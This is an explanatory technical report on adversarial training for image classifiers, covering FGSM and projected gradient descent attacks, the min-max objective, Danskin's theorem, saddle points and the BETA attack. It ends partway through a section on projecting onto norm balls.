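# Adversarial training as a minimax defence against attacks that project onto an allowed set

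## Background: adversarial examples and the attacks used in training

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool by training it on inputs that an attack has altered to increase its error. The altered inputs keep their original, correct labels. In the version that became standard, the attack changes an input in small steps and, after each step, replaces the result with the nearest input it is allowed to use. Researchers write this procedure as a min-max problem, in which training minimises a loss that the attack has maximised.

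Adversarial training addresses what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes as evasion attacks, in which the attacker modifies only the inputs to the trained model and not the training data or the model itself. Much of the research concerns images, where pixel values vary almost continuously and gradient methods apply directly.

### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

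An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x$ and returns a probability for each of several classes. How it does so depends on its parameters $\theta$, which in a neural network are the millions of weights that connect its units. For an image whose true class is $y$, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A classifier that gives an image's true class a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01 on that image. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

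Training lowers the average loss by stochastic gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The training program computes this gradient on a small random batch of images and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. It repeats this many thousands of times, drawing a new batch each time.

The same computation also gives $\nabla_x L$, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, and attacks use this gradient. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and optimises the input to increase the loss, whereas training optimises the parameters to reduce it (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*).

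Such a search produces an adversarial example, which is an input that the classifier labels wrongly even though it is very close to one the classifier labels correctly. The standard illustration still uses a panda. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a network that recognises a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks the same to human viewers.

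Three collections of labelled images supply most of the evidence:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in greyscale, 784 pixels each, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 values per image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours).
- ImageNet is far larger, with full-size photographs in 1,000 classes in its usual form and 50,000 images for validation.

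The direction of the change matters far more than its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits whose pixels range from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the results, but a classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly. Changes they computed for particular classifiers reduced accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.06.

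### What the attacker may change

The attacker's changes must be limited, because an attacker who can move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, and no classifier could recover the label from that. A threat model therefore specifies what the attacker can do and what the attacker knows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formalise what the attacker can do as a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes around each input. The inputs these changes produce form the allowed set.

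Usually the allowed set is a ball: all inputs within a distance epsilon ($\epsilon$) of the original. The shape of the ball depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Take a change to three pixel values, $\delta = (0.03, -0.04, 0)$:

| Norm | Rule | Size of $\delta$ | Usual epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | largest single change | 0.04 | 8/255 |
| $\ell_2$ | straight-line distance | 0.05 | 0.5 |
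| $\ell_1$ | sum of all changes, signs ignored | 0.07 | 12 |

The last column follows *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021), which used CIFAR-10 in its experiments. The radii are not comparable across rows. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the change has an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.7 and an $\ell_1$ size of about 96, well outside the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ balls. An $\ell_1$ limit of 12, however, lets the attacker change 12 values from 0 to 1 if the rest stay the same.

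The fraction 8/255 comes from how computers store images. An 8-bit image records each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ the attacker may raise or lower every value by up to 8 on the original scale, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Some papers write the same bound as $\epsilon = 8$. On MNIST the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit is 0.3, almost ten times as large. MNIST images are close to pure black and white, so people can still read the digits after changes of that size.

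Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) say in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that they adopted the $\ell_\infty$ limit because it makes benchmarking easier, and that realistic attackers would probably use changes that no norm ball describes well.

### From one gradient step to projected gradient descent

The simplest attack in this family came from an argument about why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, $w \cdot x$. A change $\delta$ to the input shifts this score by $w \cdot \delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$, the attacker shifts the score most by moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of input values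 and $m$ is the average size of a weight, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large shift. For example, if $m$ is 0.05 and $\epsilon$ is 8/255, each pixel value shifts the score by less than 0.002 on average, but 3,072 of them together shift it by about 4.8.

Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

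$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack moves every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Implementations then clip the result to the valid pixel range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The attack takes one gradient computation, and on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$ it made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

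For a two-class linear classifier FGSM finds the worst change in the $\ell_\infty$ ball exactly. For a deep network it may not, because the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of $x$, and by the time a pixel has moved the full epsilon the best direction may have changed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

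$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection onto the allowed set. The attack raises the loss, but it is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. The projection leaves points inside the allowed set unchanged and moves any other point to the nearest point in the set. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, this means clipping each pixel separately, while other sets take more work to project onto.

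A single pixel illustrates how PGD differs from FGSM. Suppose its original value is 100, with $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$, and its gradient is positive at first. FGSM moves the pixel to 108 in one step and stops. PGD moves it to 102, 104, 106 and 108 while the gradient stays positive. A fifth step would reach 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If changes elsewhere in the image then flip the sign of this pixel's gradient, the next step moves it back to 106.

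Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 7 attack steps of size 2 within $\epsilon = 8$, and on MNIST with 40 steps of size 0.01 within $\epsilon = 0.3$. They started each run from a random point in the ball instead of the original image, which makes the attack stronger according to Kannan and colleagues.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed change. Experimenters can rarely check every change, so they report accuracy under the attacks they tried. Because even PGD can miss the worst allowed change, this figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower it.

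FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, and hence the parameters, so running them directly on a model is a white-box attack, which requires full knowledge of the model. An attacker without that knowledge can compute adversarial examples on a substitute model and submit them to the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD kept 50.0% accuracy under seven-step white-box PGD, 64.2% when the examples came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training. The strength of a transfer attack evidently depends a good deal on how the attacker trains the substitute. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) presents an ImageNet defence aimed at transferred examples,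 and Kannan and colleagues cut its accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1% with examples from a network they had trained against a multi-step attack.

### How the attacks entered training

Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples and found them for every network and every image they tried. They used L-BFGS, a general optimisation routine, to search within valid pixel values for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label. They also added the examples to the training data, which brought a small MNIST network's ordinary test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% with a standard regulariser. But each example took a lot of computation, and training on them remained a minor experiment.

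FGSM removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on clean and FGSM images together, which reduced its error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on clean images also fell slightly, so at this stage robustness seemed to have almost no downside.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet. Training on one-step examples raised accuracy against a one-step attack at $\epsilon = 16$ from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The trained network still failed against an iterative attack, which repeats the step and clips the result as PGD does but starts from the original image. Under the strongest variant of this attack, its accuracy was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network trained without adversarial examples. They also found no benefit from training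 on iterative examples.

Mądry and colleagues got a different result on smaller images. After FGSM training, their larger CIFAR-10 network classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but 0.0% of PGD images. It did better on FGSM images than on clean ones (90.3%), a sign that it had learned to recognise the traces of that attack. After PGD training, the same design classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, and an MNIST network classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack they tried. This time, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training.

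Kannan and colleagues suggest that PGD training succeeded where Kurakin and colleagues had failed because of its random start. This can be only part of the explanation, because Kannan and colleagues' own PGD training on ImageNet also used a random start and reached only 3.9% accuracy in the white-box setting. The size of the dataset and the larger epsilon (16/255) probably account for much of the difference in results.

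### Projection-aware attacks

In plain PGD, the step and the projection are separate, and one can change either without changing the other. In this report, a projection-aware attack is one whose step is designed together with the projection that follows it. This is not an established term, and it does not refer to attacks that use a projector to shine patterns of light onto objects, such as the one in *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021).

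The distinction hardly matters with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, because the sign step and the clipping both treat each pixel separately, but it matters a great deal with an $\ell_1$ limit. The steepest step in an $\ell_1$ ball changes only the value with the largest gradient. With $\epsilon = 12$, it would change that value by 12, and clipping to the valid range of 0 to 1 would remove nearly all of the step. Croce and Hein derived the best step for the part of the $\ell_1$ ball that contains valid images and found that it typically changes more than $2\epsilon$ values, or more than 24 in this example.

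They also showed that earlier attacks had only approximated the projection onto this set, using a shortcut that tended to produce points too close to the original image and could not reach part of the set. Using the corrected attack, they found that previous work had overestimated the $\ell_1$ robustness of existing classifiers. Training with this attack produced the most $\ell_1$-robust classifier known at the time for $\epsilon = 12$, a setting in which training with standard PGD failed. More recently, *Frame the adversary* (2026) replaces the ball with an ellipsoid and derives the matching projection from scratch.

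## Stating the defence as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images and labels drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Training approximates this average with batches from the training set. In the inner problem, the parameters $\theta$ are fixed and the attacker looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss on one image the most. In the outer problem, the defender chooses $\theta$ to minimise the average of these worst-case losses. The attacker picks a separate $\delta$ for every image after seeing the parameters.

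Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. In robust optimisation, the field that grew around such problems, the goal is to find decisions whose worst outcome over a set of possible conditions is as good as possible. A few researchers had applied this idea to adversarial examples before Mądry and colleagues, but they considered the inner problem too hard and replaced the loss with a linear approximation around the original image, as FGSM does.

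### What a small value would guarantee

If a classifier labels an image wrongly, it gives the true class a probability of at most 0.5, so its loss on that image is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. So if the worst-case loss at an image is below 0.69, no allowed change can make the classifier mislabel it. If the worst-case loss averages $\rho$ over all images, some allowed change succeeds on at most a share $\rho/0.69$ of them. With $\rho = 0.07$, attackers limited to allowed changes could succeed on at most about 10% of images, whatever method they used.

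This guarantee covers only perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$ and images from the same distribution. It also requires finding the true inner maximum, which PGD can miss, so a low training loss under PGD does not prove that $\rho$ is low.

Minimising $\rho$ does not necessarily make it small, either. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues mislabeled 54.2% of test images under 20-step PGD, so its average worst-case loss on those images was at least 0.37. Their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks gave accurate classifiers. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3 on every image, and no attack can raise it. If a small network can't get its worst-case loss below 2.3, it can do no better than ignore the image.

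### Where the projection comes in

The condition $\delta \in \mathcal{S}$ limits the attacker. When a gradient step breaks this condition, PGD restores it by projecting $\delta$ back onto $\mathcal{S}$. The projection does not appear in the objective.

Other methods satisfy the condition differently. FGSM, which is exact for two-class linear classifiers, never leaves the $\ell_\infty$ ball. One can also write the change to each pixel as $\epsilon \tanh(u)$, which always lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and search over $u$ without constraints. Researchers could replace PGD with either method, where it applies, without changing the defence's objective.

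If a faulty projection returns points outside the allowed set, the classifier trains against a stronger attacker than its developers specified. If the projection reaches only part of the set, as with the $\ell_1$ shortcut that Croce and Hein corrected, the attack can miss the worst change and understate the loss.

### How well PGD solves the inner problem

The loss of a deep network is not a concave function of the input, so an attack that climbs the gradient can stop at a local maximum far below the highest one. To test whether this happens, Mądry and colleagues took five test examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the $\ell_\infty$ ball around each until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained against PGD.

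The final losses for each example clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and were much lower for the networks trained against PGD. But the runs ended at different points, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the loss seems to have many separate maxima of almost equal height, and it matters little which one an attack finds.

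This is good evidence that PGD is consistent but weaker evidence that it finds the true maximum, because 100,000 runs of one method can all miss the same narrow peak. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist. Small differences in loss can also decide whether an image crosses the boundary between two classes. Their MNIST network classified 93.2% of images correctly under one 40-step run of PGD, but 90.4% when the attacker could try 20 starting points per image. So for nearly 3% of images, a single run missed a change that would have fooled the network.

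Based on these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, will find much higher maxima than PGD does. A network robust to PGD would then be robust to all first-order attacks. They compare this with modern cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing time rather than against every conceivable attacker.

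The conjecture does not cover attackers who find a good change by other means, such as exhaustive search or an analysis of the network's structure. It also assumes that the gradients are informative. Under gradient masking, the network's gradients are useless to attackers, so PGD can fail even if the network is not robust at all.

### Which gradient the outer problem needs

Once the attack has found a change $\delta^*$ for an image, the training procedure must compute how to adjust $\theta$. This is difficult because $\delta^*$ depends on $\theta$, so the worst change may be different if the parameters change. Applying the chain rule in full would require differentiating through every step of the attack, which takes a lot of computation.

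Danskin's theorem, from 1967, seems to remove this need. Write $g(\theta, \delta)$ for the loss on one image and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} g(\theta, \delta)$ for its worst-case loss. Suppose that $\mathcal{S}$ is closed and bounded, and that $g$ has a gradient in $\theta$ that varies continuously with $\theta$ and $\delta$. The slope of $\phi$ in a direction $h$ is then

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \delta^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta g(\theta, \delta)$$

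where $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of all changes that reach the maximum. If only one change reaches it, the formula reduces to $\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta g(\theta, \delta^*)$. This is the ordinary gradient at the attacked image, with the change treated as a constant.

A one-dimensional case shows why the extra term vanishes. Let $g = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. When $\theta$ is also between $-1$ and $1$, the maximum is at $\delta = \theta$, so $\phi(\theta) = \theta^2/2$. At $\theta = 0.5$ the slope of $\phi$ is 0.5, and differentiating $g$ with respect to $\theta$ while holding $\delta$ at 0.5 also gives 0.5. The best $\delta$ changes with $\theta$, but at this maximum a small change in $\delta$ has no first-order effect on $g$. At $\theta = 2$ the maximum is at the edge, $\delta = 1$, and stays there when $\theta$ changes slightly, so both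 slopes are 1.

In practice, adversarial training therefore runs the attack, keeps the altered image and takes an ordinary gradient step on it as if it came from the dataset.

Mądry and colleagues point out that the theorem's conditions do not quite hold for real networks. Most of their networks' units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the loss has kinks. They argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds local maxima, which may not be the global maximum the theorem requires. They therefore apply the theorem to a smaller set of changes within which the local maximum is the highest point, so the training step at least reduces the loss against an attacker confined to that set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the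 theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact, and relies on the fact that adversarial training works well in practice.

The version of the theorem for losses with kinks in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) still requires at least one true maximiser. If an inexact attack returns a wrong point instead, the gradient there can be zero, which stops training altogether. For example, let $g = \theta\delta^2$ with $\theta = 1$ and $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The worst-case loss is 1, at either end, and lowering $\theta$ would reduce it. But an attack that starts at $\delta = 0$ stays there because the slope is zero, and the gradient with respect to $\theta$ at that point is also zero. A random start would almost certainly avoid the problem.

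### When the gradient step raises the worst-case loss

As a corollary of the theorem, Mądry and colleagues also claimed that a step against the gradient at any maximiser reduces the worst-case loss unless the gradient is zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, with a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss however small the learning rate.

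The following toy case, which is an illustration and not a model of a network, shows how this can happen. There are two parameters, $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the attacker chooses a number $d$ between $-1$ and $1$:

$$g = t_1 + 2 d\, t_2$$

The worst-case loss is $t_1 + 2|t_2|$. At $t = (0, 0)$ the loss is zero for every $d$, so every $d$ is a maximiser. Suppose the attack returns $d = 1$. The gradient is $(1, 2)$, and a step of size $s$ moves the parameters to $(-s, -2s)$. The loss at $d = 1$ falls to $-5s$, but the attacker can now switch to $d = -1$, where the loss is $3s$, so the worst-case loss rises from 0 to $3s$. If the attack had returned $d = 0$, the gradient would have been $(1, 0)$ and the same step would have lowered the worst-case loss to $-s$.

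This case shows the error in the corollary's proof. Mądry and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference holds for a smooth function, but at a kink the function can rise in both directions. Here it rises to $5s$ along the gradient and to $3s$ against it.

The corollary holds when there is a single maximiser, and exact ties may be rare in a deep network. But near ties cause much the same problem, because training takes steps of finite size. At $t = (0, 0.001)$ the only maximiser is $d = 1$, and a small enough step reduces the worst-case loss, but any step larger than about 0.0013 raises it. The restart experiment suggests that near ties are common, since it found many distinct changes with almost the same loss. This finding makes PGD look reliable for the inner problem, but it also gives a reason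 to doubt the gradient that PGD supplies to the outer problem.

How much harm this does depends on whether the gradients at the different maxima conflict. To first order, a step against one gradient raises the loss at another maximum only if the inner product of the two gradients is negative. In the toy case, the gradients at $d = 1$ and $d = -1$ are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, with an inner product of $-3$. If the gradients in a real network mostly point the same way, reducing the loss at one maximum reduces it at the others too.

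A step that raises the loss also doesn't have to ruin the run. In the toy case, the next attack returns $d = -1$, and the next step takes the parameters to $(-2s, 0)$, where the worst-case loss is $-2s$. Two steps with $d = 0$ would have reached the same point. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the theorem for losses convex in the parameters, where the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient, a generalised slope, of the worst-case loss. For convex functions, subgradient methods can go up on individual steps and still converge if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Neural network losses aren't convex in the parameters, so this is only a plausible reason why Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

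Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). The training program runs several attacks per image instead of one and computes the gradient for each. It then looks for the shortest weighted average of these gradients, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and steps in the opposite direction. In the toy case, attacks that return $d = 1$ and $d = -1$ give the gradients $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. Their shortest weighted average is $(1, 0)$, with a weight of one half on each, so the program steps in the direction $(-1, 0)$, which lowers the loss.

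On CIFAR-10, DDi made networks robust faster than PGD training did in the early stages, and it was more stable. These networks used smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs and had no batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using each batch's statistics. PGD training still gave better results for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Many image classifiers have both features, so the paper is mainly a correction to the theory and has less effect on practice.

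DDi also did poorly on text. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) used it to train a classifier of film reviews. Under an attack that replaces words, the classifier kept 61.1% accuracy, compared with 20.4% after ordinary training. But it was almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction, which gave the attack almost no signal to follow. When Raina and colleagues rescaled the classifier's confidence before running the attack, accuracy fell to 23.1%. They traced the overconfidence to a step in DDi that gives every update the same length, and adding that step to ordinary training also produced an overconfident classifier. The result is therefore evidence against that step, not against combining gradients.

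### Whether a saddle point exists

Mądry and colleagues call their objective a saddle point problem. Strictly, a saddle point is a choice of parameters and a choice of changes such that neither the defender nor the attacker can do better by switching their own choice alone. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, which is "pure" when neither side chooses at random. The min-max problem makes sense without a saddle point, but whether one exists affects how training behaves and whether a randomised classifier could do better.

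The test is to reverse the order of play. In the min-max problem the attacker moves second, with full knowledge of the parameters. In the max-min problem the attacker has to commit to a change for every image, and the defender then picks the best parameters against those changes. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so

$$\max_\delta \min_\theta \le \min_\theta \max_\delta$$

When the optimal choices exist, a pure equilibrium exists exactly when the two sides are equal.

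The min-max and max-min values can differ, and when they do, the game has no pure equilibrium. Suppose there is one image, the attacker can shift it left or right, and the defender has two classifiers. Classifier A fails if the image moves right, and classifier B fails if it moves left. Counting an error as 1, the min-max value is 1, because the attacker sees which classifier is in use and picks the shift that defeats it. The max-min value is 0, because the defender sees the shift and picks the classifier that handles it.

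If both sides may choose at random, the gap closes. A defender who chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin makes an error half the time whatever the attacker does, and an attacker who chooses between left and right the same way causes an error half the time whatever the defender does. These strategies form a mixed equilibrium with a value of one half. Randomising halves the defender's worst-case error, but only if the attacker must choose before seeing the result of the defender's toss.

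Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices on each side. Network weights and image changes vary continuously, but Glicksberg's theorem of 1952 extends the guarantee to continuous payoffs on closed and bounded sets. This covers cross-entropy on a finite training set if the weights and the allowed changes are restricted to such sets. It does not cover the error rate, which jumps when an image crosses a class boundary. The theorem also gives no practical way to find the equilibrium, in which the defender may have to draw a network at random from a large collection.

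The standard sufficient conditions for a pure equilibrium are that the loss is convex in the parameters and concave in the change, with both confined to closed, bounded, convex sets. The toy case $g = t_1 + 2 d\, t_2$ meets them if $t_1$ and $t_2$ must lie between $-1$ and $1$. Its equilibrium is $t = (-1, 0)$ with $d = 0$, and both orders of play give a loss of $-1$. Deep networks meet neither the convexity nor the concavity condition. A particular network may still have a pure equilibrium, but no general result guarantees one.

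Training may suffer from the lack of one. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* relates adversarial training to a game in which the attacker and defender take turns giving their best response. The attacker finds changes that fool the current model, and the defender updates the model to classify the changed inputs correctly. With the two classifiers above, this process never settles. The attacker shifts the image right to defeat A, the defender switches to B, the attacker shifts the image left, and the defender switches back to A. Real training adjusts the parameters in small steps instead of switching outright, so it need not cycle like this, but there is no general proof that it converges.

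For a single network with fixed, public parameters, the attacker moves second, so the min-max order correctly describes the defender's situation whether or not an equilibrium exists.

### Loss and error are different targets

The objective is a zero-sum game in which the attacker tries to maximise cross-entropy and the defender tries to minimise it. Both sides presumably care about the error rate, but it is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods can't optimise it directly and cross-entropy is used instead. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution is sound for the defender but not for the attacker.

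Cross-entropy divided by 0.69 is an upper bound on the error, which is 0 or 1. The defender therefore reduces the error by lowering this bound, but the attacker can raise the bound without causing an error.

Suppose there are ten classes, and one allowed change gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The model still predicts the correct class, and the cross-entropy loss is 2.2. Another allowed change gives the true class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The model now predicts the wrong class, but the loss is 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose the first change, even though only the second causes a misclassification.

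Robey and colleagues also show this happening inside a norm ball, with a linear classifier that scores three classes as $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input is $(0, -1)$, the true class is class 1, and the attacker can move the input by at most 0.8 in $\ell_2$ norm.

| Attacker's goal | Best change | Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 1 (correct) |
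| Largest lead for a wrong class | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | 3 (wrong) |

The change in the first row is the exact maximum, so PGD did not cause the failure. This change lowers the true class's score as far as possible, but the two wrong classes remain tied just below it. The change in the second row lowers the true class's score less but raises one wrong class's score above it.

Robey and colleagues overstate their objection to the usual objective when they conclude that it voids all guarantees of robustness. If the exact maximum of the cross-entropy is below 0.69, no allowed change can cause an error. The maximum is above that in both of their examples. In two-class problems the objection disappears, at least for exact maxima, because cross-entropy then depends only on the gap between the two scores. But the objection holds for a network that mislabels half its attacked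 images, as networks trained on CIFAR-10 tend to, because such a network is well outside the range where the guarantee helps.

Their alternative gives the two sides different objectives. With $f_j$ for the score of class $j$, the attacker maximises the lead of the best wrong class over the true one, and the defender minimises cross-entropy on the result:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\big], \qquad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \max_{j \neq y}\ \big[f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

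The change $\delta^*$ makes the classifier err if the largest possible lead is positive, but no allowed change can do so if it is negative. For each wrong class, the attack, called BETA (for "best targeted attack"), takes gradient steps that raise that class's lead and projects onto the allowed set after each step. It then keeps the change with the largest lead found for any wrong class.

The new formulation has a theoretical drawback that Robey and colleagues do not discuss. Danskin's theorem applies when the attacker maximises the same function that the defender minimises. In the new problem $\delta^*$ does not maximise the defender's loss, so a small change in $\delta^*$ can change that loss to first order, and the term that vanished before may no longer vanish. Their training algorithm still treats the attacked image as fixed.

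They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and tested it with five attacks, including BETA. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks for the final version and for the best version saved during training, which they chose using separate validation images.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy, best version | Lowest accuracy under attack, best version | Lowest accuracy under attack, final version |
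|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With ten steps each, the best versions differ by only 0.7 percentage points in accuracy under attack, though training with BETA also gave 1.7 points more clean accuracy. The final versions differ more clearly, because the network trained against PGD lost about four points late in training, an effect called robust overfitting, while the networks trained against BETA hardly declined. Robey and colleagues attribute this to the corrected objective, but ten-step BETA also runs nine attacks per image where PGD training runs one, so some of the benefit may come from the extra search.

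The results of testing with BETA are also relevant to the conjecture about first-order attacks. The best PGD-trained network kept 45.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD but 43.6% under 10 steps of BETA, which also uses only gradients. This doesn't strictly refute the conjecture, which concerns maxima of the loss, but it shows that a network can be somewhat less robust to gradient-based attacks than its accuracy under PGD suggests. Mądry and colleagues had tried a loss that compares class scores in a similar way, and it was no more effective than cross-entropy (46.8% accuracy after 30 steps, against 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD). BETA's advantage may therefore come more from attacking each class separately than from the change of loss.

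On nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 classifiers, BETA's accuracy estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, and BETA took about a fifth of the time. An existing targeted attack with the same number of steps produced estimates at least as close to AutoAttack's.

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora take a related approach for two-layer networks. They flip the surrogate loss about the origin, which turns it from an upper bound on the error into a lower bound, and maximise this lower bound with PGD. This lets them prove that the attack inside training converges. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, they can also bound the number of steps needed for the whole of training, whatever the network's width and starting parameters. Photographs do not meet that condition,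 so for networks like ResNet-18 the case for separate objectives still depends on experiments.

Those experiments used ten classes, and training with BETA was already much slower than training with PGD. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, BETA would need 999 attacks for every image in every batch.

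## Choosing a norm-based allowed set and computing its projection

The min-max objective works with any allowed set, but a classifier trained on one set may be fragile on another. Croce and Hein tested two published CIFAR-10 networks of the same design against $\ell_1$ changes of size 12. The network trained on $\ell_2$ changes kept 26.9% accuracy and the one trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes kept 4.9%, although both labelled around 90% of clean images correctly. Developers therefore must decide which changes they expect. An $\ell_\infty$ limit allows a faint change to every pixel, an $\ell_1$ limit allows large changes to a few pixels, and an $\ell_2$ limit falls between them.

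The choice of norm also determines how the attack computes its projection. All three balls are convex, so every point outside has exactly one nearest point inside, measured by straight-line distance whichever norm defines the ball.

### Projecting onto the three balls

Let $\delta$ be the total change to an image after a gradient step that has left the ball.

For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the attack clips each value of the change to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, the change $(0.05, -0.01, -0.04)$ becomes $(0.03, -0.01, -0.03)$.

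For an $\ell_2$ ball, the attack shrinks the whole change by one factor until its length is $\epsilon$:

$$\delta \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\,\delta$$

The change $(0.3, 0.4)$ has length 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ the factor is one half, and the result is $(0.15, 0.2)$.

For an $\ell_1$ ball, the attack subtracts the same threshold $\eta$ from the size of every value and stops at zero:

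$$\delta_i \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max(|\delta_i| - \eta,\ 0)$$

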